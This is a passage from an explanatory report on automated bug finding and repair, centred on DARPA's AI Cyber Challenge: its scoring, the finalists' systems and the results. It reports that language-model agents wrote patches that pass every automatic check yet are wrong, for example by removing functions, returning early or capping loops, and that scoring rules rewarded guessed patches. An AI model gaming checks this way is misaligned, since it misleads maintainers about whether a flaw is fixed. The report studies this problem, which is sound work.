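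Both results make sense if OSS-Fuzz catches new mistakes quickly in code it already tests, while older mistakes go unnoticed until a project joins or someone writes a better harness. Shirai and colleagues studied 878 projects and found a bug in the first fuzzing session for 36% of them. The rate had fallen below 5% by the 26th session, then settled at around 2%. It rarely reached zero, because developers kept changing the code.

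OSS-Fuzz did not always test all of a project's code. In Mbed TLS, an encryption library, the code grew over 2,247 daily measurements while the number of lines the fuzzer reached barely changed, so the tested share shrank. GitHub has also warned that some projects long enrolled in OSS-Fuzz still contain vulnerabilities.

Testing can stop altogether if a change to the project or its tools breaks the special build for fuzzing. The service then has no new version to test, even though the software still works for everybody else. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* that around 20% of enrolled projects have failing builds. A failure can last for months because the people who run the service often do not know the project and its maintainers often do not know fuzzing. Zhao and colleagues built an AI agent that repaired 62 of 128 such failures in a test. Maintainers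 accepted 29 of its repairs to real projects, including three for builds that had been failing for more than a year.

Over the same years, many researchers trained machine-learning models to recognize vulnerable code directly. *Direction for Detection*, by Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, surveyed 87 influential papers and found no clear upward trend in reported scores on the most popular test sets. Most of the models gave a yes-or-no answer, usually about one function at a time. A single function often doesn't contain enough information to decide. For example, a function that copies 200 bytes is safe if the code that calls it has already checked the length. By contrast, a fuzzer that finds a crash gives the developer the input that caused it, which shows that the program can fail.

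Ding and Le Goues also noticed that people rarely requested CVE numbers for the vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found. A printer maker that watches the CVE catalogue for flaws in its components would miss them, even though the fixes were public. The two-day median measures how fast a project repaired its own code, and users of products containing that code may have waited far longer for the fix.

### SapFix and the human reviewer

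OSS-Fuzz left repair to maintainers until July 2026, when Google began attaching machine-written patches to some reports, as *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced. Facebook had tried automatic repair in a large commercial product eight years earlier. Its tool, SapFix, worked on crashes in the company's Android app, most of them ordinary programming errors with no security consequences.

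A separate tool, Sapienz, exercised the app to find crashes and, together with a program that analyzed the source code, traced each one to a place in the code. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* describes three ways SapFix then produced a fix. For very frequent crashes, SapFix undid all or part of the change that had caused them. For more complicated ones, it tried templates drawn from engineers' past fixes. If no template fitted, it made small changes to the crashing statement until one seemed to work.

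SapFix usually generated several candidate fixes and tested each one. A candidate had to compile, stop the crash and cause no new crashes, both in tests written by developers and in those generated by Sapienz. SapFix then sent a fix that passed to an engineer. If the engineer accepted the fix, SapFix added it to the app's code. Otherwise, SapFix discarded it.

Facebook did not design the tool to release fixes on its own, probably because the tool's methods can stop a crash but break something else. Suppose the app crashes while saving a message because the recipient's name is missing. A patch that skips the save whenever the name is missing stops the crash and may pass every test, but the user loses the message. Undoing a recent change can also remove a feature that the company wanted. An engineer who knows what the code is for can spot these mistakes even if the tests do not cover them.

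Reviewers accepted some of SapFix's patches, which shipped in the released app. This was progress beyond the contest, where a machine could install anything on its own servers. But Sapienz caught these bugs before they reached users, and Facebook owned the code, employed the reviewers and controlled the release. Much of the world's software has no single owner with that much control.

### WannaCry: a patch that waited 59 days

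On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows network file sharing. The US National Security Agency had reportedly known of the flaw for years and had written an exploit for it. A month after the patch, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published that exploit. On May 12, attackers released WannaCry, a *worm*, or program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone opening a file. It encrypted each computer's files and displayed a demand for payment. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries.

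Anyone who installed the March patch during those 59 days was safe from the worm's method of spreading. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. The National Health Service identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated that the true number was above 19,000. Its technology agency had told hospitals in March and again in April to install the patch. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so obsolete software explains only a small part of the damage.

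A patch protects a machine only once someone installs it, no matter how quickly it was written. Finding the flaw years earlier might have helped, because the patch would have had years to reach machines before the exploit became public.

A change that nobody had to install stopped the original worm that day. WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address before it did anything else, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher in England, registered the address, and new infections largely stopped wherever the worm could reach it. Hutchins did not know beforehand what registering the address would do, and anyone writing a later worm could leave out the check.

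### CrowdStrike: a defense that reached everyone at once

Vendors can shorten the time to install updates by not asking the owner first. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. Attackers constantly change their methods, so CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon new files describing what to look for, and Falcon loads them automatically.

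The file that CrowdStrike sent to Windows machines on July 19, 2024, supplied 21 pieces of input to its Falcon software, which expected 20, according to the company's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Earlier files of the same kind had worked because they never made Falcon examine the 21st input. This one did, and Falcon read past the end of the memory that held the inputs, the kind of error that sanitizers catch. CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that attackers could not have exploited the bug, but Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

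Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total but many times the number that WannaCry had infected. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already loaded it crashed at every restart before they could receive a correction, so staff had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that on July 29, ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines in contact with the company was about 99% of the number before the update, within normal weekly variation.

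A defensive change sent to every machine at once can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The usual precaution is a *staged rollout*, in which a company sends a change to a small share of machines, checks that they still work, and only then sends it to more. CrowdStrike already let customers hold back new versions of the Falcon program, but not these files. After the crash, it introduced staged releases for them too. If the July file had gone first to a random 1% of the machines it crashed, and someone had noticed the failures and stopped the release, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

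Installing a patch in stages takes longer. If a company sends a patch to 1% of its machines on the first day, 10% on the second and the rest on the third, about nine in ten machines wait two days. That delay would not have mattered with WannaCry, which struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, but it would leave most machines exposed to an attacker who needs only a few hours. The company can shorten the stages, but each must last long enough for faults to appear. A crash at startup appears within minutes, but a patch that occasionally corrupts a hospital's records could pass through every stage before anyone noticed.

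## How the AI Cyber Challenge worked, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023 DARPA announced a second contest for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC. The systems of 2016 had no way to determine what a program was for. Language models offered a way, because they can read source code and its comments. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided their models, and ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, helped run the contest. Every system received the same open-source projects, written in C or Java, and had to find and repair their flaws. Unlike in the first contest, the contestants did not attack one another's programs.

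The fullest account of the final is *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 study of the contest by Cen Zhang and colleagues. They had access to the finalists' code and the organizers' database. Some of them had built the winning system and others had helped run the contest, so they knew it well but were not neutral.

### From 42 teams to seven

Forty-two teams competed for a place in the final. For the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA received nearly 40 systems and ran each on the same five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, the automation server Jenkins, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents (DARPA, 2024). The seven highest-scoring teams each won $2 million and had a year to improve their systems.

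Under DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024), a system had to submit an input that triggered a flaw, name the sanitizer that would report it, and identify the change to the project that had introduced it. Only then could it submit a patch for that flaw. A system that was good at repair but poor at searching therefore had few chances to score. DARPA removed this link for the final and changed much else:

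| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches allowed | Only for flaws the system had proved | For any flaw, with or without a proof |
| Inputs a patch had to stop | Those for one flaw the system had proved | All known inputs for the flaw, including rivals' |
| Duplicate proofs | Counted as errors | No effect on accuracy |
| Code to search | Recent changes | Whole codebases or single changes |
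| Computing | Three servers with 64 cores each | $85,000 of cloud computing |
| Models | Commercial models only | Also models the team had trained |
| Bonus for handling many kinds of flaw | Up to double the score | None |

Testing patches against rivals' inputs made the final a better test of repair. In the printer library, the faulty limit of 64 stops the 200-byte message but fails if any team submits a name of exactly 64 bytes. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) welcomes the rule because it encourages teams to fix the cause of a flaw and not just filter out one input. A faulty patch can still pass if no team finds an input that breaks it. The rule also brought back some of the direct competition between teams seen in 2016. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* reports that the company's system deliberately submitted inputs that might break other teams' patches.

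DARPA also banned "superman" defenses, its term for unrealistic patches that hide a flaw. For example, a program may crash because it releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the crash, but the program would then use more and more memory until it failed. People reviewed the patches after the final to catch tricks the automatic tests had missed.

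Before the final, the organizers held three unscored rounds, with 2, 15 and then 30 challenges. As in the final, nobody could intervene in a system's operation once a round had begun. Zhang and colleagues report that both organizers and teams found problems in these rounds that would otherwise have caused failures in the final.

### Six days without human help

The final opened on June 26, 2025, and ran for 142.7 hours, almost six days. The organizers released challenges in seven phases, with up to eight challenges running at once. Zhang and colleagues count 53 challenges, while *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report on its own system, gives 55. Both figures include five unscored challenges that came without fuzzing harnesses.

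The 48 scored challenges in the lower count came from 24 projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest project was libexif, a library that reads the information stored with digital photographs, with about 16,000 lines of code. The largest was the network analyzer Wireshark, with 4.9 million. The organizers planted 63 flaws in these projects, writing most of them by hand and modeling them on past vulnerabilities. Exact copies of the old flaws would have let a language model recall the answers from its training data. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw, but a system could also score by finding a real flaw that nobody had known about.

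In 16 of the scored challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, it had 6 hours to examine one proposed change, much as a maintainer would before accepting new code. The flaw could be outside the changed lines. For instance, a change might only switch on an old feature, letting outsiders reach an existing flaw.

The organizers took the harnesses and build tools from Google's OSS-Fuzz. A flaw counted only if a system could crash the software through one of these harnesses. This made scoring objective but excluded flaws that cause no crash, such as a missing password check, unless a special sanitizer reported them.

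Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, or about $2,500 per challenge. Anything a system submitted after overspending either budget scored no points. Systems therefore had to ration their resources without information about how hard the later challenges would be. Kim, Han and colleagues planned for about 1,500 processor cores on each whole-codebase challenge and 3,000 on each challenge involving a single code change. A finalist in 2016 had 1,280 cores for the entire contest.

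### How a system earned points

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, an idle machine could have come third. In the AI Cyber Challenge it would have scored zero, because points came only from correct submissions. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes four kinds:

| Submission | Points at once | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 |
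| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Correct assessment of a warning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct bundle | up to 7 | up to 5 |

The warnings imitated the often mistaken reports that developers get from automatic code checkers. The organizers sent out 13 warnings, 5 of them false, and a system had to judge whether each one was correct. A *bundle* stated that a proof, a patch and a warning, or any two of them, concerned the same flaw, so that a maintainer would not have to work out which belonged together.

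The first three kinds of submission lost value steadily until the deadline:

value = full points × (0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × time allowed))

The formula gave full points at the start and half at the end, so speed could at most double a submission's value. A correct patch submitted at the last minute still earned more than a proof submitted immediately. For a warning, time was counted from when the organizers sent it. A bundle had no separate time adjustment. It earned half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points for matching them to a warning. Under DARPA's guide, any wrong pairing reduced the credit for the warning to zero, so a wrong bundle could lose at most 4 points, although Zhang and colleagues put the maximum loss at 7.

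Finally, the organizers multiplied each challenge's total by a number that depended on accuracy. Let *r* be the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. Then:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Since 1 − *r* is the share of submissions that were wrong, a system lost a fraction of its points equal to that share raised to the fourth power. At 90% accuracy the loss is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. At 50% it is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, and at 40% it is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. These last two match the 6% and 13% that Zhang and colleagues quote. At 20% the loss reaches 41%.

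A second working proof of the same flaw counted neither for nor against a team, because extra proofs help to test patches. A patch that applied cleanly to the code but failed the project's tests was also neutral, because human developers routinely revise patches after such failures. A redundant patch, however, counted as an error, because a maintainer would have had to read it unnecessarily.

Suppose the printer library had been a 12-hour challenge. After 3 hours, a system submits the 200-byte message as its proof. After 4 hours the organizers send a correct warning about the copying code, and 2 hours later the system confirms it. At the same moment the system submits a patch and bundles all three. The table shows its score with the correct limit of 63 and with the faulty limit of 64, assuming that a rival has submitted the 64-byte name:

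| | Limit of 63 | Limit of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof: 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Patch: 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) | 4.5 | 0 |
| Assessment: 1 × (0.5 + 6/16) | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Bundle | 6.125 | −0.875 |
| Sum | 13.25 | 1.75 |
| Accuracy multiplier | 1 | 0.9375 |
| **Score** | **13.25** | **1.64** |

Most of the difference comes from the lost patch and bundle. The accuracy multiplier lowers the score by only 0.11 points, although half of the submissions were wrong. If the system with the correct patch had also sent one useless patch, its accuracy would have fallen to 80% and its score by 0.02 points. The rule was much more lenient than a volunteer maintainer would be, because a maintainer has to read a useless patch no matter how many good ones came with it.

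The multiplier applied to each challenge separately, so a team's overall accuracy did not determine its loss. Team Atlanta, the winner, put Theori's overall accuracy of 44.4% into the formula and got a multiplier of 0.9044, a loss of 9.6%. But in Kim, Han and colleagues' score table, Theori's points total 227.0 before the penalty and 210.68 after it, a loss of 7.2%.

### Two ways to find a flaw

Five of the seven finalists both used fuzzing with help from a language model and had a model reason its way to an input that triggers a flaw. The other two, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, relied on fuzzing to prove that a flaw existed.

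A fuzzer needs good starting inputs. Five teams collected samples from public sources before the contest, and most also had a model read the harness and create new ones. The model usually wrote a short Python program to generate the input rather than writing the input directly. This makes sense for formats that contain lengths or checksums, which a program calculates exactly and a model may get wrong.

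Models also helped when the fuzzer got stuck. The system showed the model code that no input had reached and prompted it to write an input that would reach it. Symbolic execution had done this job in 2016, and in the HaCRS experiment of 2017 untrained people had helped by working out what input a program required. Shellphish, which had also competed in the earlier contest, had a model write a grammar, a set of rules for building valid inputs, and improve it as the fuzzer reported which code remained untested. Team Atlanta still used symbolic execution, but had to do substantial work on existing tools before they could handle large real programs.

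The reasoning method started from suspicious places in the code. Systems collected these from language models, programs that analyze code without running it, and lists of functions that programmers often misuse. Most of the suspicions were false, so the systems then ranked them. Theori asked a model whether a suspected flaw was real and used the probability the model assigned to its answer to measure confidence. Shellphish combined weighted votes from several tools and models.

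An *agent*, a language model that can run tools and choose its next step, then tried to write an input that would trigger the suspected bug. Several teams treated reaching the suspicious code and making it fail as separate tasks. Before trying again, the agent could check which code had run, or stop the program in a debugger and inspect its memory.

The two methods could help each other because an input that narrowly failed for one was often a good starting point for the other. Suppose the printer library accepts only messages that begin with a particular four-byte code. A model reads the source and writes a message with the right code, but it miscounts and sets the length to 60, which is too short to cause an overflow. The system passes this message to the fuzzer. The fuzzer doesn't have to guess the four-byte code, and three in four random changes to the length byte now cause the overflow.

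The fuzzer can also help the model. A fuzzer that started from recorded traffic may send many messages with short names that reach the copying code. Given one of these messages, the model can read the code, notice that nothing checks the name's length, and set the length to 200. All five teams that used both methods passed the model's attempts to the fuzzer, and three of them also passed the fuzzer's results to the model.

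### The patch loop

The finalists' repair methods had the same basic shape. SapFix, Facebook's repair tool, had followed a similar procedure, but there an engineer made the final decision. In the contest, the system had to decide for itself:

1. **Find the root cause.** The sanitizer reports where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake. In the printer library it points to the copying code, but the missing check may belong in the function that read the message. Four teams made this a separate step.
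2. **Write a candidate fix.** The model receives the crash report and looks up related code until it has enough to propose a change.
3. **Build the software.** If it does not compile, the model receives the error message and tries again.
4. **Replay the proof.** The original input must no longer cause a crash. Some systems replayed one proof at this stage, and others replayed every proof they had.
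5. **Run the project's tests.** These may show that the patch has broken something else. 42-b3yond-6ug skipped this step.
6. **Look for ways around the patch.** Shellphish fuzzed the repaired program for five minutes. Fuzzing Brain, whose full team name is "All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain", did so for 25 seconds, and only for patches written without a proof. Three teams also asked a model to judge the patch.
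7. **Remove duplicates and submit.** One good patch may stop many different crashes, so several systems calculated the smallest set of patches that covered all their proofs.

If a patch failed any check, the system sent the model back to an earlier step, usually with a description of the failure. Building and testing one patch on a large project could take ten minutes or more, so a system could not simply try thousands of them.

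The loop can establish only that a patch is *plausible*, meaning that it builds, stops the known crashes and passes the available tests. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes Team Atlanta's repair system, reports that some of the system's agents quickly produced plausible patches that removed a function or made it return early. If all the agents had run at once and the first plausible patch had been accepted, these poor patches would often have been chosen. The system therefore ran its more reliable agents first and turned to the others only if those failed.

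The same system used its patches to recognize duplicate crashes. It replayed each new crash on the versions it had already repaired. If an existing patch stopped the crash, the system treated it as a duplicate and did no more work on it. This works well if the patch is correct. But a patch that disables a whole function may also stop crashes with other causes, and the system would then treat those flaws as solved.

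### ATLANTIS, Buttercup and RoboDuck

Team Atlanta was a collaboration between Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Its system, ATLANTIS, consisted of several systems running side by side. One searched C programs, another searched Java programs, and a third worked on both languages with more cautious methods. Two more handled patches and warnings. The systems shared as little as possible so that a failure in one would not stop the rest. The cautious search system received 37% of the budget for models and the repair system 25%. For repair, Team Atlanta used six agents of its own and two open-source ones, because it considered several specialized agents easier to build than one that handles everything.

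Even this design had weak points. Team Atlanta had set ATLANTIS not to patch harnesses, which it identified by the word "fuzz" in a file's path. Hours before the submission deadline, team members noticed that the organizers' test projects had "ossfuzz" in their names, so ATLANTIS would not have patched anything in them. They fixed the rule in time, though no project in the final had such a name.

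Trail of Bits gave language models less freedom. Its system, Buttercup, followed a fixed sequence of steps its engineers had designed and used a model only where conventional tools fell short. For repair, one agent looked for the cause, another wrote the patch, and others retrieved code or analyzed failures. Zhang and colleagues report that the company avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-priced ones were good enough for small, well-defined tasks. A fixed sequence makes a system more predictable and its costs easier to control, but the engineers have to foresee the steps a problem will require.

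RoboDuck, built by Theori, a security company based in Austin, Texas, went furthest in letting agents decide what to read and try. Conventional analysis produced thousands of suspected flaws, and the agents investigated the most promising ones, wrote inputs to trigger them and repaired what they found. RoboDuck also checked the organizers' warnings against its list of suspected flaws. It marked a warning false if nothing on the list matched, and changed its answer if new evidence appeared. ATLANTIS and Buttercup confirmed a warning only when they had a matching proof. They could never mark one false, because failing to find a proof does not show that none exists.

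The three teams also differed on whether to submit patches for flaws they had not proved. ATLANTIS and Buttercup never did, while Theori's RoboDuck did so only after waiting at least 45 minutes, and only if it had already succeeded with proved flaws. Trail of Bits, which worked out its rivals' strategies from interviews before the results came out, reports that Theori allowed up to two such patches for each one backed by a proof.

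The scoring rules made it reasonable to guess at patches. A proved flaw could bring three accurate submissions (the proof, the patch and the bundle) worth up to 12 points. If a team added two guessed patches and both were wrong, two errors in five submissions would lower the score by 2.6%, or about 0.3 points. A correct guess earned at least 3 points, so guessing would gain points on average if more than about one pair in ten contained a correct patch. A maintainer who received the same patches would have to reject up to 19 bad ones for each good one.

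The other four finalists made different choices again:

| Team | System | Finding flaws | Writing patches | Patches without a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | ATLANTIS | Several independent systems using both methods | Eight agents of different designs | No |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | Fuzzing and model-written inputs in a fixed workflow | Specialized agents | No |
| Theori | RoboDuck | Agents investigating suspected flaws | Agents that consult other agents | Yes |
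| Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | Mostly model reasoning | One agent design with 23 strategies | Yes |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | Both methods, with the widest range of tools | An agent and a simpler model-based patcher | No |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Fuzzing from model-written starting inputs | One agent with 16 settings | No |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Fuzzing from model-written starting inputs | Cheaper models first, then costlier ones | Yes |

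Language models wrote more than 90% of FuzzingBrain's own code. Artiphishell had 53 components and needed a purpose-built platform to coordinate them. Lacrosse updated a cyber reasoning system that was almost ten years old.

Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway!* (2025) lists prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three teams. To collect a prize, a team had to publish its system under an open-source license. The AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* includes all seven systems, along with the challenges and the contest software. The version of ATLANTIS that competed is much harder to run than to download, because it needs a large cloud installation and paid access to several companies' models. Team Atlanta therefore began work on a smaller version for a single workstation.

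## What the AI Cyber Challenge results show

On August 8, 2025, DARPA announced that the seven finalist systems had together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. A flaw counts as found if any one system found it. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) also reports that the systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, at about $152 per task.

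A maintainer would normally run one system. The best system in the contest, Team Atlanta's ATLANTIS, submitted 43 accepted proofs of vulnerability. It also submitted 37 patches, 31 of which were correct. The table gives the same figures for every team, excluding duplicates. The numbers of correct submissions are calculated from the accuracy rates in *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues' study of the contest.

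| Team | Score | Accepted proofs | Correct patches | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 (84%) | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 (79%) | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 (32%) | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 (23%) | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 (100%) | $57,800 |
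| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 (75%) | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 (33%) | $7,800 |

These totals seem to include real flaws as well as planted ones. The fourth-placed team reports on its project site, FuzzingBrain, that it found 28 flaws in the contest, six of them zero-days, and the table also lists 28 accepted proofs for it. ATLANTIS found more real flaws than any other system, so it probably found fewer than 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or less than 68%, and correctly patched no more than 31, or just under half.

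### Conflicting counts

At the award ceremony, the contest's manager, Carney, listed 70 planted flaws in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, of which the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. The contest's administrator later reviewed the total and reduced it to 63, which is also the number Zhang and colleagues count in the scored challenges. With the same 54 flaws found and 43 patched, the percentages rose to 86% and 68%. DARPA's corrected announcement mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems had identified. The systems patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they had identified (43 of 54).

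In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), with patches taking two hours on average. Results were much better in the final, but only partly because the systems had improved. The finalists also had far more computing power and newer models, and they no longer had to prove a flaw before patching it.

Counts of the real flaws differ too. DARPA announced 18, of which the systems had patched 11, all in Java programs. They patched none of the six in C programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation group for open-source security, reports that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced and confirmed 27 issues. The later counts are probably higher because checking continued after the ceremony, but the three organizations may also have grouped related bugs differently. Maintainers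 had independently found and fixed one of DARPA's 18, a flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines.

### What $152 paid for

The $152 was the cost per success, not per patch. Carney's slides define a success as any proof, patch, assessment of a warning, or bundle, so repairing a single flaw could produce several successes.

Duplicate submissions probably lowered the $152 cost per success much further. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes, but the accuracy rates in *SoK* imply only about 430 correct submissions without duplicates. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

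The $359,000 works out to about $3,600 for each of the 99 correct patches in the table, including the cost of finding the flaws. Theori spent the least per correct patch, about $1,600, while ATLANTIS spent about $3,300. These figures exclude the salaries of the people who spent two years building the systems. They are still modest beside the bug bounties that DARPA uses for comparison. Companies pay these rewards, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, to people who report flaws.

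### Most of the winner's lead came from staying up

ATLANTIS scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits' Buttercup. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Several of them helped build ATLANTIS, so they had no obvious reason to understate its technical superiority.

Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck were competitive early on, but Buttercup stopped making much progress after the third of the contest's seven phases and RoboDuck after the fourth. The most likely cause was a third-phase challenge based on Wireshark. Compiling it produced 47 test programs of about 21 gigabytes each, roughly a terabyte in all, which could fill a system's disks and crash it. RoboDuck also seems to have still been working on first-phase challenges at that point. The cause remains uncertain because the teams sent the organizers only selected records of their systems' activity.

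Other systems failed in more ordinary ways. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory early in the contest and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug had 41 accepted proofs, almost as many as the winner, but lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission code. Shellphish set its language model budget incorrectly and spent only $2,900 of the $50,000 available. Even ATLANTIS, Team Atlanta's winning system, did nothing on the challenges from Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, although it kept signaling that it was running.

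Accuracy decided second place. Theori led Trail of Bits by 7 points before the penalty for wrong submissions, which put it 8.7 points behind and left it with $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Before anyone released the data, Trail of Bits (2025) suspected that accuracy was the deciding factor.

Trail of Bits also argues that language models were worth the money, since the two top teams spent the most on them. The seven teams rank in the same order by model spending as by score, except that Theori and Fuzzing Brain swap places. But a system that keeps running also keeps spending on models, so stability may explain at least part of this match.

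### What fuzzing found and what it missed

A system could miss a flaw because the flaw was hard to find or because the system had crashed. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on all 63 planted flaws. They ran it on every harness that led to a flaw, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per run, and repeated the experiment three times.

Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often had to follow stricter formats. These results overstate fuzzing's effectiveness for two reasons. The researchers ran only harnesses they knew could reach a flaw, while a contest system faced 47 harnesses in Wireshark alone. The organizers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find, because they wanted those challenges to test whether systems could patch flaws and recognize duplicates.

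The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. No system found all of them, but six of the seven each found between 7 and 16. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges where a system had to examine one proposed change, which gave it a strong hint about where to look.

One of the 22 was in Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain a file whose name begins with "../", which means "one folder up". If the library follows that path, an attacker can write files outside the folder the user chose. A program can remove such sequences from the name, but it must first decode any encoded characters. In this challenge, the library removed the sequences before decoding. An attacker could write each dot as "%2e", the code for a dot in web addresses, so the "../" would get past the removal step and reappear after decoding. A fuzzer that happens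 to produce half of this encoding usually gets no sign that it is getting closer. A language model can read the code, identify the wrong order and write a file name that exploits it.

The evidence that the results depended on language models is indirect, because nobody has rerun the contest systems without them. But Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain relied almost entirely on basic fuzzing and language models, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. The two teams that used an older technique to steer a fuzzer toward changed code made no unique finds with it in the single-change challenges.

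If the systems found 54 flaws in total and fuzzing could not find 22 of those, then they found 32 of the 34 that fuzzing could. Individual systems missed many more of these easier flaws, often for mundane reasons:

- One flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run. The organizers ran each proof 100 times, but some systems tested theirs once and threw away valid proofs.
- A flaw in dav1d, a video decoder, needed a different sanitizer from the usual one. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.
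- Five overflows in shadowsocks-libev, a program for getting around internet censorship, were in the same function on different lines. Some systems mistook them for one flaw.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had worked reliably throughout. This partly reflects the contest, which rewarded steady work on many moderately difficult problems more than success on a few very hard ones.

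Fuzzing and the contest systems both missed seven planted flaws. To trigger one in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, an input had to be encrypted and then converted to text, and models made mistakes somewhere in that process. Most of the others made PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, hang or run out of memory. One easily triggered hang kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach the deeper flaws, and no system tried temporarily fixing that hang to continue.

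### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested patching separately, with two simple agents. MultiRetrieval, a small agent from ATLANTIS, searches the code and writes a patch. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent. The researchers gave each agent the sanitizer's report and an input that triggered the flaw. Each agent had three attempts at each flaw and could write up to three patches per attempt. Two experts then examined the patches that built, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests.

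| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | Wrong on manual review | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

Without the manual review, both agents would have appeared to repair more than 80% of the 63 planted flaws, when in fact they had repaired about half.

Another flaw in Commons Compress shows how a wrong patch can pass. Archives often contain symbolic links, which are small files that point to other files or folders. For example, an archive might contain a folder called "releases" and a link called "current" that points to "releases/v2". This link is relative, meaning that its target is given relative to the link's own location. A malicious archive could contain a link that points outside the folder it is being unpacked into, so that unpacking it writes files somewhere the user never intended.

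The correct repair checks where each link leads, rejects it if the target is outside the folder, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The wrong patch also rewrote the link as an absolute path. If a user unpacked the archive in /home/ana/project, "current" would point to /home/ana/project/releases/v2. The patch stops the attack, and the link works at first. But if the user moves the project or copies it to another computer, the link breaks because it still points to the old location. The project's tests did not check for this change in behavior.

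Other patches treated a symptom without fixing the underlying flaw. When a program looped forever, an agent would often stop the loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the mistake that caused it. This prevents the hang but may also stop the program before it finishes processing a legitimate large file. A patch for libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures. One patch for systemd stopped a crash by removing an instruction that released memory, but the program then slowly used up memory.

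The seven finalists submitted 202 patches, not counting duplicates, and about half were wrong. Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted 89 of the 103 wrong patches, mostly in bursts on one or two challenges. The other five teams together got 82% right. The share of correct patches ranged from 23% for Fuzzing Brain to 100% for Shellphish. Shellphish submitted only 11 patches, after fuzzing each repaired program for five minutes, and may also have been lucky in which flaws it tried. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits submitted more patches than Shellphish and got 84% and 79% of them right.

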